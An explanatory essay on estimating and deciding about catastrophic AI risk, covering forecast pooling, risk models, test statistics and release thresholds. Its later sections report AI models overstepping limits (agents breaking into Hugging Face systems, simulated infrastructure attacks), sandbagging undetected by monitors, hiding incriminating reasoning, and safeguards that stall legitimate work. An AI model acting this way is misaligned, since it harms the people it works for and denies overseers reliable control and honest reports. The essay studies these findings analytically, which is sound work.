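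Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 0.1, 1, 5 and 50 percent. The table shows three ways of pooling these forecasts, and how each result changes if one expert revises their forecast. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers.

| Way of pooling | Original forecasts | If 50 percent becomes 5 percent | If one 0.1 percent becomes one in a billion |
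|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 11.2% | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Geometric mean | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

If a decision maker thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, her own probability is the arithmetic mean of theirs, as it was for the organiser with two meteorologists. Her decision can depend on how she combines the forecasts. For example, if a safeguard costs 3 units and prevents a loss of 100, she should buy it if she uses the arithmetic mean, but not if she uses either of the other two methods.

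The objection to the arithmetic mean is that one expert supplies 10 of its 11.2 percentage points. He may have misread the question, or he may say "50 percent" whenever he doesn't know. The median protects against this, but it would still be 1 percent if the two highest forecasts were both 99 percent.

The argument for the geometric mean is that experts on rare events often disagree by factors of ten or a hundred, and averaging logarithms treats a factor of ten the same in either direction. If the geometric mean is taken of odds, it also gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after pooling, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 and 50 percent, and then evidence arrives that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean of their odds gives 50 percent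 in either order, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 50 percent if they update first and 77 percent if they pool first.

The 77 percent is correct for someone who thought either expert might be right, although it looks like a flaw in the arithmetic mean. The evidence also favours the expert who took the catastrophe more seriously, so that expert should now get more weight. The geometric mean has a worse problem, because one overconfident sceptic can pull it almost to zero.

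The arithmetic mean is therefore the best starting point for a decision about a very large loss. A decision maker who distrusts an expert can give him less weight. If she cuts the weight of the expert who said 50 percent from 20 to 5 percent and divides the rest equally among the other experts, the pooled probability is 4 percent, which is four times the median and still high enough to justify the safeguard.

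Sometimes no single number can adequately summarise a group's forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project involving 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. If two such groups were nearly equal in size, the median of everyone's forecasts would depend on which group had one more member, so reporting both groups' figures is more informative.

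### Multiplying the steps of an attack

A panel gives a probability for the whole catastrophe, which makes it hard to see where two experts disagree. A risk model asks them about the parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models of cyberattacks, using a procedure that they set out in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model calculates

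expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

To take invented figures, if 50 groups each make 100 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of causing $200,000 of damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. The researchers calculate the chance of success from the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it, which they take from a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. They assume that the attacker must succeed at every step, so they multiply the chances of the steps together. If an attack has five steps, and each has a 46 percent chance of success given success at the one before, the overall chance is about 2 percent.

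The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from past attacks. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two collections of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. For a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered these questions. The model had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them, a procedure called a Delphi study.

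Collecting only experts' best guesses and multiplying them would be much quicker, but it would not give the expected harm. People asked for a best guess tend to give the mode, and the product of several modes is not the mean of the total or any other useful summary of it. Murray and colleagues use a formula that puts the mean of a quantity at (lowest + 4 × mode + highest)/6. Suppose an expert's best guess for the number of attackers is 20, with a fitted range of 10 to 150. The mean is then (10 + 80 + 150)/6 = 40, twice the best guess. If the means for the number of attempts and the damage are also twice the best guesses, and the three quantities are independent, the expected harm is eight times the product of the best guesses.

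Replacing the modes with means doesn't fully solve the problem. As with the machine whose disaster rate was uncertain, an analyst has to work out the overall chance under each view before averaging. Suppose one expert thinks attackers have a 50 percent chance of success at each of five steps, and another thinks they have a 90 percent chance. The overall chance of success is 3 percent under the first view and 59 percent under the second, which average 31 percent. If the analyst instead averages the experts' answers at each step, each step has a 70 percent chance of success, and the overall chance is only 17 percent.

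To avoid both errors, the researchers fit a distribution to each answer and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times. In each run they pick one expert and draw every factor from that expert's distributions. Together, the runs give a predictive distribution of the damage. In the ransomware model, more than three quarters of the runs produced less damage than the mean, and a small share of very bad runs made up much of the expected loss.

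For the other eight risk models, a language model supplied the estimates by playing the parts of five invented experts. When the researchers compared it with the human experts on the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplied through the model, these differences could make the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the language model's. With the best AI systems as of October 2025, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

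The inputs have weaknesses too. Neither collection of hacking problems covers deceiving people, so performance on technical tasks has to stand in for it. One human expert gave a factor a value one-third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because he had overlooked that figure. But cybercrime is common enough for data to expose some errors within a few years, which forecasters can't expect for a catastrophe. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In the ninth LEAP survey, the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

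### Scenarios that nobody has data on

A risk model covers only the scenarios that someone has put into it, and gives all others a risk of zero. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a way to move events from the third group into the second, so that models can include them.

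They follow the example of a US government exercise on terrorism insurance, in which the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. No such attack has happened, but a scenario this specific lets an insurer count the buildings and workers inside the affected area.

For AI, an agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe and send it to underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate how often to expect such an event and how much it would cost. The agency would add the result to its running total, publish the story and the estimates, and begin again. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, so that nobody judges the probability of their own story.

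If the underwriters expect an event once in 200 years, with a loss of $80 billion, it adds $400 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relies on history, and has a 25 percent chance of thinking of the event unaided, will count $100 million of this on average and miss the other $300 million. The advantage of the organised process shrinks if such analysts get better at imagining disasters themselves.

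Frequency is the hardest part to estimate. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise mainly had to provide loss figures. The probability of a bomb on that particular corner at that hour is practically zero, so underwriters would have to estimate the frequency of the whole class of similar attacks. If they included two scenarios from the same class, they would count the same risk twice.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the underwriters' loss estimates are not checked against actual losses. They assume that the errors average zero, in which case errors make the total less precise but don't bias it. If vivid stories lead underwriters to overestimate losses, more rounds of the exercise will add to the bias. They also assume that the expected loss from each event is finite, which can be false when the distribution of losses has a heavy tail. An agency that has written a hundred stories may also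 become too confident that it has thought of everything.

The method is therefore better at finding neglected dangers than at measuring them. A developer who reads a plausible account of a power grid failure can test for it, even if the underwriters' estimate of how often it would happen is wrong by a factor of ten.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

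| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this long would be free of failures less than 5 percent of the time. A developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure to show in this way that a billion uses will cause fewer than one failure on average.

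Even this weak guarantee requires the tests to be independent and to resemble actual use. Asking ten questions a hundred times each does not amount to a thousand independent tests. The tests must also be able to reveal failures, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that testing may miss the risks of a system that conceals what it can do.

### Extrapolating from small tests to large-scale use

A model that refuses a query in one trial may still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 trials, and a test that records only success or failure can miss this risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for every query in a small sample, then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

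The forecast relies on a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. If one query in *n* has an elicitation probability above *Q*, the logarithm of *Q* tends to shrink towards zero as a power of *n*. The researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extrapolate it to larger *n*.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. Extending the pattern gives the rest of the table:

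| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, she would almost certainly have seen no failures, and the 3/n bound would have allowed up to 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses. The extrapolation predicts about 1.3, which is far more useful but depends on the pattern continuing. The extrapolation also implies about a three-in-four chance of at least one harmful answer, although even the worst query usually doesn't produce one.

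Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's 2024 Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to the whole sample.

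The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these forecasts probably gave one tiny probability in place of another, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

The method also worked on a different kind of behaviour. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer would give the model more power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. They forecast how likely the model was to choose that answer under the worst of many thousands of instructions. The average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's choices on these questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

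These forecasts can be checked, which is their main advantage over a panel's. But the checks used sets only up to about a thousand times the size of the sample, and those sets came from the same source as the sample. Real users change their behaviour, and an attacker who meets a refusal will try something the developer never sampled. The method forecasts how often a known kind of bad answer will appear, but not how likely someone is to act on it or how much harm would result.

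### AI systems as forecasters

All of these methods need many estimates, and experts are slow and expensive. If AI systems forecast as well as the best people, they could supply thousands of estimates. The main comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics. According to Epoch AI, scores run from 0 to a perfect 100, and an uninformed guess scores 50.

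Superforecasters were still ahead of every model in October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). They remained first in early July 2026 with a score of 69.3, as the company Lightning Rod reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, but several models were close behind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the latest results. The best system, from Cassi AI, is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), meaning that a gap of that size would be unsurprising if the two were equally accurate. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind have p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system also ranks above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. On a preliminary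 ranking based only on the database questions, 17 entries rank above the superforecasters.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, especially with so few questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring code, counts 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters and 521 database questions. Each type makes up half the overall score, so one market question has about nine times the weight of a database question.

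Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster adds that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. The institute agrees that the comparison grows less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

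Direct contests between AI and human forecasters have been less favourable to AI, but they are older. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of professionals outscored a team of the best AI systems in four successive quarters up to mid-2025, although one of the four margins could have been due to chance. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended the trend and estimated that the best systems were still slightly behind the top professionals and would catch up in about six months.

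### From common questions to rare ones

A good score on ForecastBench is evidence that a forecaster uses base rates well, keeps up with the news and isn't overconfident. These skills should help her estimate the common inputs to a risk model, such as the number of ransomware attacks next year. The score is much weaker evidence that she can tell a risk of 0.08 percent from one of 1 percent.

ForecastBench bases its scores on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.08 percent adds (0.01 − 0.0008)², or about 0.00008, to her expected penalty. Saying 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore understate every rare risk twelvefold with little effect on her leaderboard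 position.

Large groups of rare events can expose errors in small probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 independent events a probability of 0.1 percent and the true chance is 1 percent, about ten will happen instead of the one her forecasts imply. Software failures or small accidents could make up such a group. ForecastBench is also due to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026, which could show whether outcomes exceed a forecaster's 95 percent quantile more than 5 percent of the time. Neither test would cover global catastrophes, which are too few and too unlike everyday events.

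A smaller disaster would partly test these forecasts. In the ninth LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave it 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters see a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035, so the public's lower forecast can be partly tested within a decade.

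But 50 deaths are far fewer than 10 percent of humanity, about 800 million people. The panellists also disagreed about how smaller disasters affect the risk of one that large. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill so many people. After a disaster that killed 50 people, a panellist with this view might lower her forecast of a global catastrophe, while another might raise his because the disaster showed that AI systems were already causing serious harm.

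## Deciding whether to release a model

A developer with a finished model has to turn forecasts of its dangers into a choice. In the simplest version she chooses once, either releasing the model with no way to withdraw it or holding it back for good. Release gains B if no catastrophe follows and loses L if one does, and holding back gains nothing. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected gain from release is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when

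p < B / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 999, this break-even probability is 0.1 percent. The same formula gives the fundraiser's 50 percent limit for rain, where B and L are both $1,000. As with the rain, the developer needs only the probability from a forecaster, and often just whether it is above or below the limit.

The limit is as sensitive to the gain as to the loss. A developer who overstates the gain B tenfold raises her limit from 0.1 to about 1 percent. Holding back the model can also cause a loss, for example because software keeps flaws that the model would have found. If that loss is 4 units, the limit rises to (1 + 4)/1,000, or 0.5 percent.

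### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose each test exactly reproduces the conditions of release, so that the failure rate in tests equals the probability of catastrophe. Before testing, the developer considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* tests without a failure, the mean of her updated distribution (the posterior mean) is 1/(n + 2), which reaches 0.1 percent after 998 tests. If she instead waits until the 95 percent upper bound, roughly 3/n, falls to 0.1 percent, she needs about 3,000 tests.

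If the developer believes her prior, she should use the posterior mean for a single, final choice, because the expected gain is linear in the probability. After 3,000 clean tests, her posterior mean is 0.033 percent, about a third of the upper bound, so waiting for the upper bound to fall far enough has the same effect as tripling L. If she thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as L implies, she should raise L rather than the confidence level.

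The stricter rule makes more sense for someone who distrusts the prior, such as a regulator who has to approve other people's models. This table shows how often a model would pass each rule, given its true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Expected gain from release | Chance of 998 clean tests | Chance of 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.8 | 82% | 55% |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 61% | 22% |
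| 0.1% | 0 | 37% | 5% |
| 0.2% | −1 | 14% | 0.2% |

The stricter rule releases at most 5 percent of models whose failure rate is above the limit, whatever anyone believed beforehand, but it also blocks almost half of the models with a failure rate of 0.02 percent. Blocking one of those models loses 0.8 units, nearly as much as wrongly releasing a model with a failure rate of 0.2 percent. Which rule does less harm overall depends on the mix of models that developers submit.

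The chance of passing also depends on how developers respond to a failed test. Suppose that each time a model fails, its developer makes a change that doesn't affect the true failure rate, then restarts the count. If that rate is 0.2 percent, the model has a 52 percent chance of passing the 998-test rule within five attempts, but only about a 1 percent chance of passing the stricter rule.

Both rules have weaknesses that more tests don't fix. The posterior mean depends heavily on the prior. Under a uniform prior, the developer expects a catastrophe half the time before she runs any tests, and few people would build a model they thought was that dangerous. If she instead assumes a 50 percent chance that the model is perfectly safe and spreads the rest evenly over all failure rates, her posterior mean falls below 0.1 percent after only 30 clean tests.

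The upper bound needs no prior, but it needs tests that can reveal failures. Suppose the developer with the more hopeful prior allows a 1 percent chance that her tests are blind to failures, perhaps because the model recognises them and behaves well. Blind tests always come out clean, so a long clean record roughly doubles her probability that they are blind, to 2 percent. If they are blind, she has learned nothing about the model, and her estimate of its failure rate is still the 25 percent she began with. Her overall estimate therefore settles at about 2 percent of 25 percent, or 0.5 percent, which is five times the limit, however many tests she runs.

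A release also covers many uses. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in N uses after *n* clean tests is N/(n + N + 1). To keep this below 0.1 percent for a million uses, the developer would need about 999 million clean tests. If one bad answer could cause a catastrophe, clean tests alone cannot justify releasing a widely used model. The developer also needs other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm or that safeguards would stop it.

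### Deriving a limit from growth and survival

Whatever the evidence, the developer needs a limit to compare it with. One way to set that limit is to measure the benefits and the catastrophe on the same scale. The economist Charles Jones does this for AI as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI raises economic growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and he asks how large a risk society should accept.

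The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which Jones calls γ and Weitzman called η. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 they consume in it. With γ = 2, that makes the utility of a year 7 − 1/c, where *c* is consumption relative to today's average. A year is worth 6 at today's consumption, 6.9 at ten times as much, and never more than 7. People at today's consumption would therefore lose far more by dying than they could gain from any increase in wealth.

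Jones assumes that without AI consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and that 1 percent of people die each year. Adding up discounted utility over the whole future gives 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the total becomes 341.7. Society should then accept a risk δ as long as (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the limit is 4.9 percent. Unlimited consumption from the first day would bring the total only to 350, which allows a risk of 7.1 percent. Jones's limits for other assumptions are:

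| Risk aversion, γ | Growth of 10 percent | Growth of 10 percent, and death rates halve | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Halving the death rate raises the limit so much because it doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Anyone who opposes AI on safety grounds therefore has to consider the lives that medical advances might save, and wealth alone isn't a sufficient argument in its favour.

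In a simpler version, society chooses how many years to run an AI that brings 10 percent growth and an annual risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 1 percent and γ is 1, the best choice is 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, the best choice is 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the best choice is not to run the AI at all, for every value of γ that Jones considers. Jones describes both annual risks as "completely made up", so the example mainly shows how much doubling the risk can change the decision.

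These figures apply to the whole technology, so none of them can serve directly as a limit for a single model. A society that accepted a total risk of 4.9 percent from a hundred equally dangerous releases could allow only about 0.05 percent for each. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and their limits would be lower. Limits would also differ between rich and poor, because poorer people have more reason to take the gamble. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, compared with 13 times for someone who consumes twice the average.

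### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Other industries set limits without deriving them from a model like Jones's. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

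Both are *risk thresholds*, limits on the probability and severity of harm that a decision maker will accept. AI companies have mostly used *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because a company can't be sure that a capability threshold keeps risk acceptable until it has decided how much risk is acceptable. They add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize taking a risk, helps it spend its safety budget consistently, and leaves it free to replace a safeguard with a better one.

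Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and whoever sets it has to weigh harms against benefits for everyone affected. An accident record can't be used to correct the estimates, as it can in aviation, and a tenfold underestimate would turn a risk of 0.3 percent into 0.03 percent, which is below a 0.1 percent limit.

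Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose, for example, that a regulator decides a model may raise the annual chance of a biological attack by at most 0.1 percentage points. Analysts think five groups are trying to carry one out, each with a 0.01 percent chance of success. The limit then allows each group's chance to rise by 0.02 percentage points, to 0.03 percent. The capability threshold is the level of help that triples a group's chance of success, and testers need to find an exercise that shows whether a model gives that much help.

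Every step of this is open to argument, but people can have that argument before a particular model is ready and revenue depends on its release. The disadvantage is that the threshold goes out of date when the world changes. If ten groups were trying instead of five, the same limit would allow each group's chance of success only to double. A developer who kept testing for a threefold increase would be using too lenient a threshold and could not tell this from her test results.

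### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the *High* level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the *Critical* level if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

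The test for release sets no numerical limit on risk, although the definition of severe harm includes numbers. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as judged by an internal advisory group and the company's leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Two executives could correctly apply this test to the same evidence and still disagree, since one might accept a risk of up to 1 percent and the other only 0.01 percent.

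Deciding whether a model has reached a level can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm puts safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, and a miss leaves them off one that does. OpenAI says it wants tests with both high precision (few false alarms among the models flagged) and high recall (few misses), but in doubtful cases it considers a miss worse. It treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what users will eventually get out of a model. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, the company either finds a way to overcome this or uses a conservative upper bound.

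OpenAI went further in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that this coding model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. OpenAI based this judgment on three tests: professional hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. It considers a model that fails any of them to be below High, but passing all three does not prove that a model is High.

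Suppose OpenAI had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model was High, and that 20 percent of models below High would pass all three tests anyway. After a pass, the chance that it is High is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36 percent. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile when that chance is above 5 percent, so treating the model as High is clearly right. But OpenAI states neither a probability nor how much worse a miss would be. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any model, because no finite set of tests brings the probability to zero. The phrase has a definite meaning only because OpenAI tied it to particular tests, and it will lose that meaning once every new model passes them.

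A small difference in ability may also determine the decision. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on the hacking puzzles, but it scored 90 percent to the predecessor's 87 on the web flaws, which OpenAI uses to judge how consistently a model performs. The predecessor had fallen short of High on consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges, so if this test determined the rating, the two models were about one challenge apart.

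The wording became less careful as it spread. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post. Someone who read only the post would think OpenAI had found that the model reached that level, when it had applied the label as a precaution. That mistake could affect a later forecast that uses the release as evidence of how fast abilities are growing.

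If this was a false alarm, it did little harm. OpenAI still released the model. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and, according to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's explanation for software developers, sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. The company expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic. When a false alarm does so little harm, even a small chance of a miss justifies the precaution.

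### The safety margin in the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a way to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. They may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable with a safety margin included.

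The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It must allow for three sources of error:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may have missed some of what the model can do, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- Users, or the model itself, may get around the safeguards.

All three mostly concern ways a model could turn out more dangerous than it looked, so the code treats underestimating risk as the worse error. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be or what probability of harm is acceptable. Developers have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use words like "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of numbers. They also have to explain their margin to the EU's AI Office, so the office can compare different companies' choices.

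The size of a sensible margin follows from the quantile rule. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some scale of ability, and testers measure 70. They think its true ability is normally distributed around 70, and a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm. They should then compare the threshold with the 95 percent quantile of the model's ability:

| Standard deviation of the testers' error | 95 percent quantile | Chance that true ability exceeds 80 | Decision |
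|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 78.2 | 2.3% | No extra safeguards |
| 10 points | 86.4 | 15.9% | Extra safeguards |

A fixed margin of 10 points would treat the two cases alike. The code refers to the accuracy of earlier assessments, which suggests a margin that varies with the testers' error. A developer could estimate that error from how far users later pushed its older models beyond their tested scores. A fixed margin written into the code would have been easier to enforce, but too strict for well-understood risks and too lax for new ones.

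Some companies use an early-warning threshold for a similar purpose. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, describe how Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level, and sped up its work on safeguards. An alert like this gives a company time to prepare, which is a different benefit from making a miss less likely. It requires both an estimate of current ability and a forecast of how quickly ability will grow. The EU code also calls for such a forecast, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

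### GPT-6 Astra: from a possible to an actual Critical model

OpenAI faced a harder version of the decision six months after GPT-5.3-Codex. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

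A false alarm is much more disruptive at this level, because the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and extended automatic monitoring to all of the model's activity as an agent. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether those controls met the standard for a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework, so that standard was not settled.

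Further tests removed most of the doubt about Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI classified it as Critical on September 1. The "cannot rule out" standard had worked as intended, because the precautions began more than three weeks before the evidence was complete.

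OpenAI released Astra two days later. Most users got a restricted version, and at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The decision therefore rested on the safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 83 percent. OpenAI also relies on other safeguards, such as action against suspicious accounts and classifiers that check for misuse, so the refusal rate alone doesn't give the chance of a successful attack.

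The other danger was that Astra might attack something on its own. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a simulation that tempted a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests, since a hundred tests without an attempted attack would still be compatible with a rate of 3 percent. It also depends on whether Astra behaves the same way outside the simulation.

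OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, gives a reason for caution about the second point. OpenAI monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work. Astra can control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Even so, the results make it more likely that a test that found no problem was unable to detect one, and repeating the same kind of test can't correct for that.

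OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It gave no probability for that harm, so an outsider who accepts every test result still can't tell whether the company thinks the remaining risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The company treated a premature release as the worse error when it delayed Astra and restricted access to its abilities. It evidently also thought a long delay would have drawbacks, because it released the model within four weeks of its first warning.

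### The cost of holding back

Excessive caution causes losses too, though they are harder to see than a catastrophe. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when software uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also notes.

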